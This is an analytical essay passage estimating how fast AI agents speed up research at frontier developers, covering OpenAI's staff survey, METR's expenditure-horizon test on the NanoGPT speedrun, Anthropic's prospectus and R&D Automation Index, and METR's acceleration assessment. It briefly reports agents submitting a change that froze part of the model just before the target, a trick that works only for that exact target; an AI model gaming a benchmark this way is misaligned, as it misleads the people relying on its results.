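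The other side can answer that some ideas show a benefit only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in algorithms has mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until the developer had enough training compute to take advantage of it, so agents could make many discoveries without improving the models. But developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looking for algorithms to suit them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for others.

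*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids the dispute by explicitly leaving out bottlenecks in experimental and training compute. It examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, so its results aren't evidence that compute won't be a bottleneck. OpenAI's September report listed compute as a possible constraint that could matter more as others ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). One would expect compute to matter more in this way if σ is below 1.

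Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They argue that one can judge whether progress is feeding on itself today without settling the shape of the function, using only the current elasticities, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when one input or the AI's capability rises by 1%. For inputs that a developer buys, one can read these off its budget. A developer that minimises costs will move money between staff and compute until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research, and at that point each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If the developer doesn't quite minimise costs, the shares still show what it believes each input is worth. Spending shares are also the basis for a composite input.

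This approach measures today's weights but not how long they will last. If σ is below 1, labour's weight shrinks as agents multiply, so a measurement from 2026 would overstate what more agents could do in 2028. Predicting that change requires σ, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to estimate it. Developers could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would be expensive, though using AI labour in the experiment would make it cheaper. They could also ask managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both, which would be cheaper still. The answers would show whether σ is above or below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), the product of the first two factors equals the third. If σ is below 1, the product is smaller, because doubling one input without the other achieves little, and if σ is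 above 1, it is larger.

### What OpenAI's staff would trade for their agents

OpenAI's November report includes something close to such a survey, which asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to iXBT, 101 people took part.

These two answers are enough to estimate both the weights on compute and staff and the speed-up from agents, though the calculation is the author's arithmetic and not OpenAI's. Assume a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. Let *s* be the factor by which agents multiply a team's output. A team that is indifferent between having agents with 70% of its compute and having no agents with all of it must produce the same either way, and likewise for 60% of its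 staff:

s × 0.7^γ = 1

s × 0.6^(1−γ) = 1

The solution gives compute a weight (γ) of about 0.59 and staff a weight of about 0.41, so *s* is about 1.23. Agents would make research at OpenAI 23% faster with staff and compute unchanged, which is an AI-attributable acceleration. The gain is larger in terms of labour alone, because if a team would give up 40% of its people in exchange for agents, agents make each remaining person worth 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 people.

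| Change in assumptions | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.23x |
| Compute and staff are perfect substitutes | 1.21x |
| Compute and staff are near-perfect complements | Up to 1.43x |
| Doubling both inputs raises output 1.68x (weights sum to 0.75) | 1.17x |
| Doubling both inputs raises output 2.38x (weights sum to 1.25) | 1.30x |
| Agents use a tenth of the team's compute, which experiments would otherwise get | 1.25x |

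The speed-up doesn't depend much on the choice of function. Very different values of σ fit the same two answers, so the survey barely constrains σ. It also can't be used to estimate returns to scale, because the answers fix only the ratio of the two weights, not their sum.

The weights can be compared with spending. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 imply total expenses of $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for customer inference. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all gone on research, compute would have been 59% of research spending, and the true share must be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a staff weight of one third, the compute question gives a speed-up of 1.27x and the headcount question gives 1.19x, so the two survey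 answers no longer agree exactly but are still similar.

The larger doubts concern what respondents had in mind. They may have taken "frontier coding agents" to mean only the newest agents, in which case 1.23x leaves out whatever older ones contributed. Three months is also a short period. A team could rely on experiments it had already run, or it could struggle because it had forgotten how to work without agents, which would make agents look more valuable than they are. Some people would refuse to trade away colleagues whatever the effect on output. If the median answer without such loyalty were 50% of headcount, the speed-up would be 1.27x. The medians may also come from different people, so a typical respondent's own answers may imply a speed-up other than 1.23x.

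A gain of 20–30% is still a better guess than the multiples of four or eight from polls and code counts, because the question made people compare agents with resources they would miss. It is also more consistent with those multiples than it seems. If agents quadrupled what each researcher could do, as the median respondent in Anthropic's poll estimated, a staff weight of 0.41 would reduce that to 1.77x for research as a whole.

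With the same weights, dividing output by compute understates acceleration at a developer that is buying chips quickly. If its research compute triples in a year while its staff stays the same, output rises to 1.91x without agents and 2.36x with them. Even with agents making research 23% faster, output per unit of compute falls to 0.79x.

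## METR's comparison of humans and AI agents per dollar

The costs of researchers, agents and experiments can all be measured in dollars, and in July 2026 METR used dollars to compare people with AI agents on a single research problem. The result, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, is a budget rather than an acceleration figure. It is the amount of money up to which an agent improves something at least as much as people would by spending the same amount.

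### Where the curves cross

The method requires a problem with a numerical score, such as the time it takes to train a small model. It compares two curves of improvement against total spending, one for people and one for the agent. Spending should include wages, tokens (the units of text developers use to price their models) and compute for experiments. Agents typically lead at first because they find easy gains cheaply, then level off while people keep finding more. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

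Suppose people gain 1% for every $2,000, while an agent gains 2% from its first $1,000 and nothing afterwards. After $1,000 the agent leads 2% to 0.5%. At $4,000 both have gained 2%, so the horizon is $4,000. A sensible manager would spend $1,000 on the agent and then hire people, which saves $3,000 because the same 2% would have cost $4,000 in wages. METR thinks this saving, which can't exceed the horizon, reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

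Under what METR calls an apple-picking model, running the agent twice for $2,000 would gain the manager less than 4%. Agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and once one run has found them, another run on the same problem has little left to find. For the same reason, the horizon will probably be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

METR points out in its note on scoring agents that the horizon has no finite value if the agent beats people at every budget. The horizon is also unstable if the two curves have similar slopes. If agents led at every budget across frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions. One could still report an agent's cost per 1% of improvement.

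### The human price of a 1% speed-up

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate how much human work it took to cut training time by 1%, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of training time, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had the model Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records the contributors described, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an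 hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The correction depends on six recollections, and METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to a price between about $1,600 and $3,900. Both methods also missed some of the work. One contributor spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas in general, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. If the other contributor did the same, the price from the interviews would more than double, to about $4,700. The human curve also leaves out the cost of chips, but this matters less because each contributor used only $3,000–4,000 worth in total.

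METR could draw the human side of the comparison as a straight line because the labour needed for each 1% cut in training time hardly changed as that time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. It doubts that the cost of each 1% cut would stay so stable over a wider range.

### Six agent runs

METR then ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from the March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and chips over five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers its set-up wasteful but doubts that a cheaper one would move the horizons much. Where an agent's curve is already flat, reaching the same gain for less money does not move the crossing.

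Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best score will appear to make progress by luck. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. People would have charged about $3,750 for a 1.5% speed-up, well below the run's $10,000 budget.

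The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth merging. The rejected changes included freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, which works only for that exact target. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data.

METR estimates that all human work on the speedrun took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. Since an agent's cost saving can't exceed its horizon, the best of the six agents saved at most 1.3% of that sum. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on this problem.

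The test's biggest limit is that its conclusion doesn't extend to people who work with agents. A person who chose the ideas and discarded the brittle ones might achieve more with an agent than either could alone, though METR also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help. OpenAI's researchers, who would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents, were valuing agents that they direct themselves, so METR's small horizons don't contradict their valuation.

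METR also cautions that the curves are hard to measure where progress comes in rare breakthroughs, and that much of AI research has no single score to improve. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training would inflate the agents' results. METR discarded some earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, because the models seemed to remember improvements that people had made since. The newest models in the test are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the horizons describe agents from around the middle of 2026.

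### At $600 an hour

METR chose $150 an hour to match a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. A researcher who earns $1.2 million for the same 2,000 hours costs $600 an hour, which raises the human price of a 1% speed-up to $9,600. This case falls just outside the range of prices METR tested. The last two columns below show the speed-up at which the curves cross, calculated by dividing METR's horizons by the human price.

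| Human price of 1% | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speed-up at crossing, Opus 4.8 | Speed-up at crossing, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.32% | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.44% | 0.94% |

At $9,600 per 1%, the horizons would be roughly $13,800 and $9,000. The same agents would then look about four times as good as in METR's main estimate. The two largest Opus 4.8 figures exceed the run's budget, so they presumably assume that the agent would have found nothing more with extra money.

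METR argues that the ranking of models should largely survive a wrong guess about wages. Suppose an agent's gain is c × x^e, where x is spending, c is the agent's ability and e, which is below 1, is the same for all agents. People gain x ÷ p, where p is their price per 1%. The curves cross where these are equal:

x = (c × p)^(1/(1 − e))

When one agent's horizon is divided by another's, p cancels. A mistake about wages multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking or ratios.

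Real agents have different values of e. At $1,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5 ranks above Opus 4.8 because it did slightly better at very low spending, while Opus 4.8 gained more at higher spending. METR describes the ranking as "roughly preserved", which is fair for the two higher prices.

METR also expects the speed-up at the crossing to be more stable than the horizon. This is true for Opus 4.8 between $2,500 and $10,000, where the horizon more than quadruples and the speed-up rises by only 9%. It is not true between $1,000 and $2,500, where the speed-up rises 11-fold. The horizon is therefore a reasonable way to rank agents on the same problem at the same prices, but its dollar amount means little without the wage used to calculate it.

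### Pricing a whole developer

Calculating a whole developer's output per dollar requires pricing its staff, its chips and its own models, and there is more than one defensible price for each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public share sale, helps show how much those prices can differ.

Tokens are the clearest example of a gap between price and the cost of provision. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). On average, a dollar's worth of Claude cost the company about 15 cents to provide. If OpenAI's costs are similar, the $2,400 of inference that its median researcher used each day in October cost the company about $350. Tokens were only 10–30%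 of the cost of METR's runs, so counting them at 15 cents on the dollar would make a run 9–26% cheaper.

But 15 cents may be too low. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. If so, every token its researchers use is one it can't sell, and the true cost of internal use could be close to the list price. The same tokens would cost a developer with idle chips much less.

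The hourly cost of staff is harder to calculate when much of their pay comes in shares. A researcher who receives a $300,000 salary and $900,000 a year in shares costs $150 an hour if only the salary counts, or $600 if the shares count too. Paying in shares uses no cash, but it reduces existing owners' stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an "adjusted" operating profit of $1,618 million. Companies commonly leave stock-based pay out of adjusted profits, so it may account for much of the $2.3 billion difference.

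Two developers could do the same research on the same chips and report different output per dollar, depending on how they obtain the chips and when they count the cost. A developer that buys $10 billion of chips could count the whole sum in the first year or $2 billion in each of five years. If it rented the same chips, it would also pay for the owner's profit. Anthropic's costs include cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The company records these costs as capacity becomes available, and some contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. When demand exceeds supply, it buys short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit.

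Commitments to future spending are a poor substitute for actual spending. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, but only about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, and much of the capacity they cover will also serve customers.

Falling token prices can make research look more productive even if it proceeds as before. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because its price is lower and partly because it is more efficient. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research, $40 million of it on agents at list prices. If the agents' work becomes 40% cheaper and nothing else changes, the bill falls to $84 million and output per dollar rises by 19%, but research is no faster. A measure of speed would value both years' tokens at the same prices,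 much as the count of "effective researchers" adjusts for rising wages.

It is hard to say what counts as the same token, since researchers tend to switch to the newest model. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A developer may therefore spend more on agents each year even as the price of a given capability falls.

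### Compute's share of research spending

Dollars can also track automation directly, through the capital share of research spending, which tends to rise as compute replaces labour. Chan and colleagues suggest that tax definitions of research and development could make this share comparable between companies. They would read it alongside the breakdown of compute by use, which helps show whether companies are spending more on agents or on training. They also mention a broader measure, by Trammell, of how far AI research could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A laboratory run entirely by agents would still score low on this measure if people had to build its chips.

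Anthropic's accounts allow a rough calculation of the capital share of its research and development spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, a 4.9-fold rise from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. Total research and development spending rose about fivefold, so compute's share of it barely changed while Anthropic's code per engineer climbed steeply.

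The capital share may have stayed flat because agents added to the work of Anthropic's staff without replacing any of them. Spending on staff may also have kept pace with spending on compute, particularly if staff received much of their pay in stock while the company's value rose sharply. Or inference for agents may be too small compared with training to show up in the total. Because any of these could explain the result, a flat share is weak evidence that automation has stalled.

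The level of compute's share of research spending is less certain than its trend. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total costs of $16.98 billion for the half-year. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and about $3.2 billion for sales and marketing leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration. Research compute was at least 52% of that, so its share of research spending alone must be higher. If the $2.3 billion adjustment were all stock-based pay for researchers, leaving it out would raise the 52% to 65%, a far larger change than the share seems to have undergone in a year of rapid automation.

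The prospectus also lowers the minimum capital share for 2025 from 59% to 52%. Epoch AI's figures implied total expenses of $9.7 billion, but Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Another $1.5 billion was a legal settlement, which leaves $3.8 billion of other costs. The new share is calculated from that $3.8 billion and Epoch AI's $4.1 billion for research compute.

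All these shares depend on how Anthropic divides its compute bill. The company uses one pool of compute for all workloads and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between research and serving customers. If it changed the rule for splitting the cost, its research spending figure could rise or fall without any change in the research.

The most dramatic per-dollar figure in the prospectus is revenue per dollar of compute, which is unrelated to research. It rose more than fivefold, from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and then demand surged. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so outsiders can't yet make the same calculations for it.

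## AI's share of code and research output

Spending figures measure automation only indirectly. A developer can instead report the percentage of its work that AI did, which makes the developer's total output the denominator.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

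"Leads" is one level on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). (O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks.) The last column below follows from Anthropic's statements that more than 90% of its work is at level 3 or above and that none is at level 5.

| Level | AI's part in a task | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | None, or an occasional convenience such as looking something up | Under 10%, together with level 2 |
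| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | See above |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | More than 64% |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

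Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, a procedure it calls "quite subjective". Anthropic applied the scale to its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. These records probably overrepresent work that leaves a written trace, such as tasks handed to agents, and miss unwritten decisions, such as a researcher dropping a bad idea over lunch.

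The percentage also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a developer samples 100 tasks and finds that AI led 26 of them. If each of those 26 would take a person one hour and each of the other 74 would take four, AI led 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Two developers' percentages are comparable only if they weight tasks the same way.

Anthropic's own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges problems including AI's evaluation of AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A lenient rater would distort the figure most at the boundary between level 3 ("collaborates") and level 4 ("leads"). If the rater promoted one in ten "collaborates" tasks to "leads", the true August figure would be about 19%. But the same rater would have been unlikely to produce a figure below 1% in February,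 unless very little work had reached level 3 by then. So leniency alone probably can't explain the rise if Anthropic used the same rater for both months. If it used a newer model for August, it would need to rate February's records again with that model to make the figures comparable.

Some of the steepness comes from using level 4 as the cutoff. If 90% of the work was at level 3 in February and the rest was at level 2, the average level rose only from 2.9 to 3.2 by August. The average shows how a modest change in how closely people direct their agents can move a large share of the work past the cutoff, but it isn't a better measure, because the steps between levels may not be equal.

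### Comparing large and small developers

A share has no units, so it is easy to compare. A developer with 50 people and one with 5,000 can both report 26%, though the smaller one could hardly match the roughly 30,000 agents Anthropic was running at any one time in August. Neither has to reveal its headcount, compute or budget. According to Business Today, Anthropic says other developers could regularly publish the same measurement.

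Unlike output per researcher, a share also stays usable as the human staff shrinks, because it can't exceed 100%. But a fully automated developer would report 100% whether its research was standing still or doubling in speed every month.

A share does not measure speed, even when it is well below the ceiling. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but a share alone can't support that claim. If agents take over a quarter of the work and do it as fast as people did, the index rises from zero to 25% but research is no faster.

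AI's share of research can rise while total output falls. If a developer doing 100 units of research, 26 of them led by AI, canceled 30 units of human-led projects, AI's share would rise from 26% to 37% while total output fell by 30%.

### Code at Anthropic and Google

AI's share of code is an older and simpler measure than the index. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite an early 2026 figure of 50% of new code at Google, and Google has since put the share at 75%. These percentages may not be comparable, because each company has to decide who wrote a line that an agent drafted and an engineer then rewrote.

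*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, much less than the companies' own figures. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise AI-generated functions in more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The estimate covers developers in general and predates most of 2026's coding agents. It is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on a company's own attribution of code to AI.

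AI can write a high share of code without people writing less of it. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is measured from 2024, when people wrote almost all of the code. If Claude's share after the rise was 80%, people wrote 1.6 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, and if it was 95%, they wrote 0.4 times as much. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" is consistent with either an increase or a decrease.

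A 75% share of code also doesn't mean that AI can do hard tasks alone. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, it published success rates for AI on real tasks inside the company. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads them as showing that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google's data cover only one period, so they show no trend. They are consistent with a 75% share of code, because engineers can break a long job into short requests and correct the failures, and the share counts the resulting lines however much supervision they needed.

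### From a share to a speed-up

Amdahl's law converts a share into a speed-up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about computers that run parts of a program in parallel, but it holds for any job whose parts take up time one after another. Let *p* be the fraction of the original time that one part took, and *k* the factor by which that part gets faster. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

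Suppose coding takes 30% of research time and AI cuts coding time by 80%, which makes coding five times as fast. The other work still takes 70% of the original time and coding now takes 6%, so the job takes 76% as long and the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.76, or 1.32x. If coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43x.

The table shows how much the answer depends on assumptions about time, so the 80% share of merged code should not go straight into the formula.

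| Assumption | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Research is all coding, and AI's 80% of it takes no time | 20% | 5x |
| Coding is 30% of research time, and AI removes 80% of that | 76% | 1.32x |
| The same, but AI's lines were the easy ones and took only half of coding time | 85% | 1.18x |
| The same again, but checking AI's code takes 5% of the original time | 90% | 1.11x |

The lower rows show that a share weighted by volume can't stand in for one weighted by time, though they are not forecasts for Anthropic. A Redwood Research post from April 2026 gives a low-confidence guess that AI sped up labour at Anthropic by about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. By Amdahl's law, a 1.55x speedup means that AI removed about 35% of working time. So AI could write four fifths of a company's code while saving its staff about a third of their time.

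If the 26% of work that Claude leads in the index took people no time, and everything else went on as before, research labour would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead at least half of the work to double the pace this way, and Anthropic uses a doubling as a safety threshold. With the staff weight of 0.41 implied by OpenAI's survey, a 1.35x speedup in labour becomes 1.13x for research as a whole.

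The 1.35x figure leaves out the time people still spend supervising, correcting and approving the work that Claude leads, which makes it too high, and any time saved on the work on which Claude only collaborates, which makes it too low. If that 64% took half as long as before, and the 26% that Claude leads took a fifth as long, the whole would be 2.1 times as fast. For comparison, Naam says that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 26% share could be right whether AI contributed a lot or a little to that acceleration.

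### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law uses each part's share of time before the speed-up, but an index for August measures August's work, which already reflects any speed-up from agents. Suppose the 26% is a share of the hours people spend now, and agents have made that part five times as fast. Without agents, today's work would take 0.74 + 0.26 × 5 = 2.04 times as long, so the speed-up is 2.04x. This exceeds the 1.35x maximum calculated by treating 26% as the share before the speed-up.

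That higher number assumes the developer would have done all of today's work by hand, which is often untrue. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. If a team of ten finishes its planned work for the month and an agent also does a cleanup of that size, then measured in the hours people would have needed, the agent did 48 of the team's 58 person-months, or 83%, and the team was 5.8 times as productive. But the planned work went no faster than it would have without the agent. The fixes have some value, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time, since otherwise someone would have assigned an engineer to them.

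Anthropic avoided this problem in the poll of its research teams by asking only about projects that people would have worked on regardless. The index has no such restriction if it samples whatever work people did in August.

When code takes less effort to write, people also change how they do the research they had planned. Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs as much code as before, so an eightfold rise in code would require an eightfold rise in research, and Anthropic claims nothing close to that. Its engineers evidently use more code for each result, perhaps by building tools they would once have done without. METR's formula, which turned the eightfold rise into a 2.8x gain for the researcher, allows for this by letting code partly replace other work. If coding takes half of working time, as in METR's calculation, Amdahl's law gives only 1.78x. A team that chooses its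 mix of work well should gain at least that much, because it could always keep its old mix.

But the work that AI does not speed up may also grow, because every extra code change needs checking and people may have to do it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which cites Amdahl's law to explain why. Anthropic now also uses an automated reviewer to read proposed changes. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

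### Pull requests, projects and releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studies another company, which gave its developers a "2x" mandate. Pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for the shared code, rose 2.09x per developer. Over the study, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

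If those changes cover the same period, pull requests with a human review rose only 1.6x per developer, while those without one rose about sixfold. Whether the company became twice as productive therefore depends partly on whether an unreviewed change counts as much as a reviewed one. The evidence on quality is fairly reassuring, because the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and merging a lot of bad code would probably have raised it. However, developers revert only the mistakes they notice, and a developer told to double the number of pull requests can split one change into two.

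AI-written pull requests also took about 22% longer from start to finish than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The study can't fully rule out that harder tasks account for part of the difference.

The gains shrink further between code and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools, and compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The table traces the 180% increase through to releases. Its right-hand column is a rough conversion that credits AI with all output above the level without it.

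| Output counted | Growth with AI | AI's implied share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2.8x | 64% |
| Projects | 1.5x | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3x | 23% |

Depending on what one counts, AI accounts for either nearly two thirds or less than a quarter of the output of the same developers using the same tools. The paper also covers four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use didn't rise.

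Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks between writing code and shipping it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. In the production function that Whitfill and Wu used for compute and labour, that elasticity and equal weights would limit the gain to 1.26x, however much AI effort were added. The limit would rise to about 1.5x if human effort had a weight of 30%.

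GitHub developers are an imperfect guide to AI companies. Many of their projects were never meant for release, and others may take months to reach it, so releases could still catch up. AI companies also have better access to new agents and more reason to reorganise their work around them. But their code is even further from the final product than an app developer's, because experiments, training runs and decisions about what to try next come in between. A share of code, whether 80% or 75%, therefore measures an early step in making that product.

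## METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress per year

METR's report of 5 November 2026 measures how much capability Anthropic's models gain per calendar year. Unlike AI's share of the work, this figure measures speed directly, and its denominator is time rather than an input. METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this applies only to "well-specified" tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade.

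### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents and records of which staff contributed to which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

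METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut anything non-public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the cut material, which they did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

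Both may have a point, but outsiders can check little beyond the benchmark trend. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

### The change in slope

The benchmark trend comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR compares how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

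acceleration = points per year since October 2025 ÷ points per year before

The result is 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*. That implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained in one year roughly what had previously taken it two.

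METR divides Anthropic's recent rate of progress by its past rate rather than by an input, so a slow past raises the acceleration figure. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more typical rate for those years was 20 points, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45x.

The confidence interval doesn't account for these doubts. Across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x. It falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores could be misleading instead.

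METR's wider judgement of "around twice" also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most staff on the project hold this view, though some disagreement remains. They had reason to be sceptical at the start because progress tends to get harder and to need ever more compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input.

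Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In August it told the public that the speed-up from AI was large but still short of a doubling, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in it. KSL reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.)

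### Compute that keeps growing

To explain the change in slope, METR had to consider the inputs it had left out of the measure. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because training compute did not start growing faster. This does not mean that training compute stayed the same.

Capability scores tend to rise by a similar number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose that tripling training compute adds nine points, and that Anthropic triples it every year. Compute then adds nine points every year, however large the training runs have become:

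| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per year from compute | 9 | 9 | 1x |
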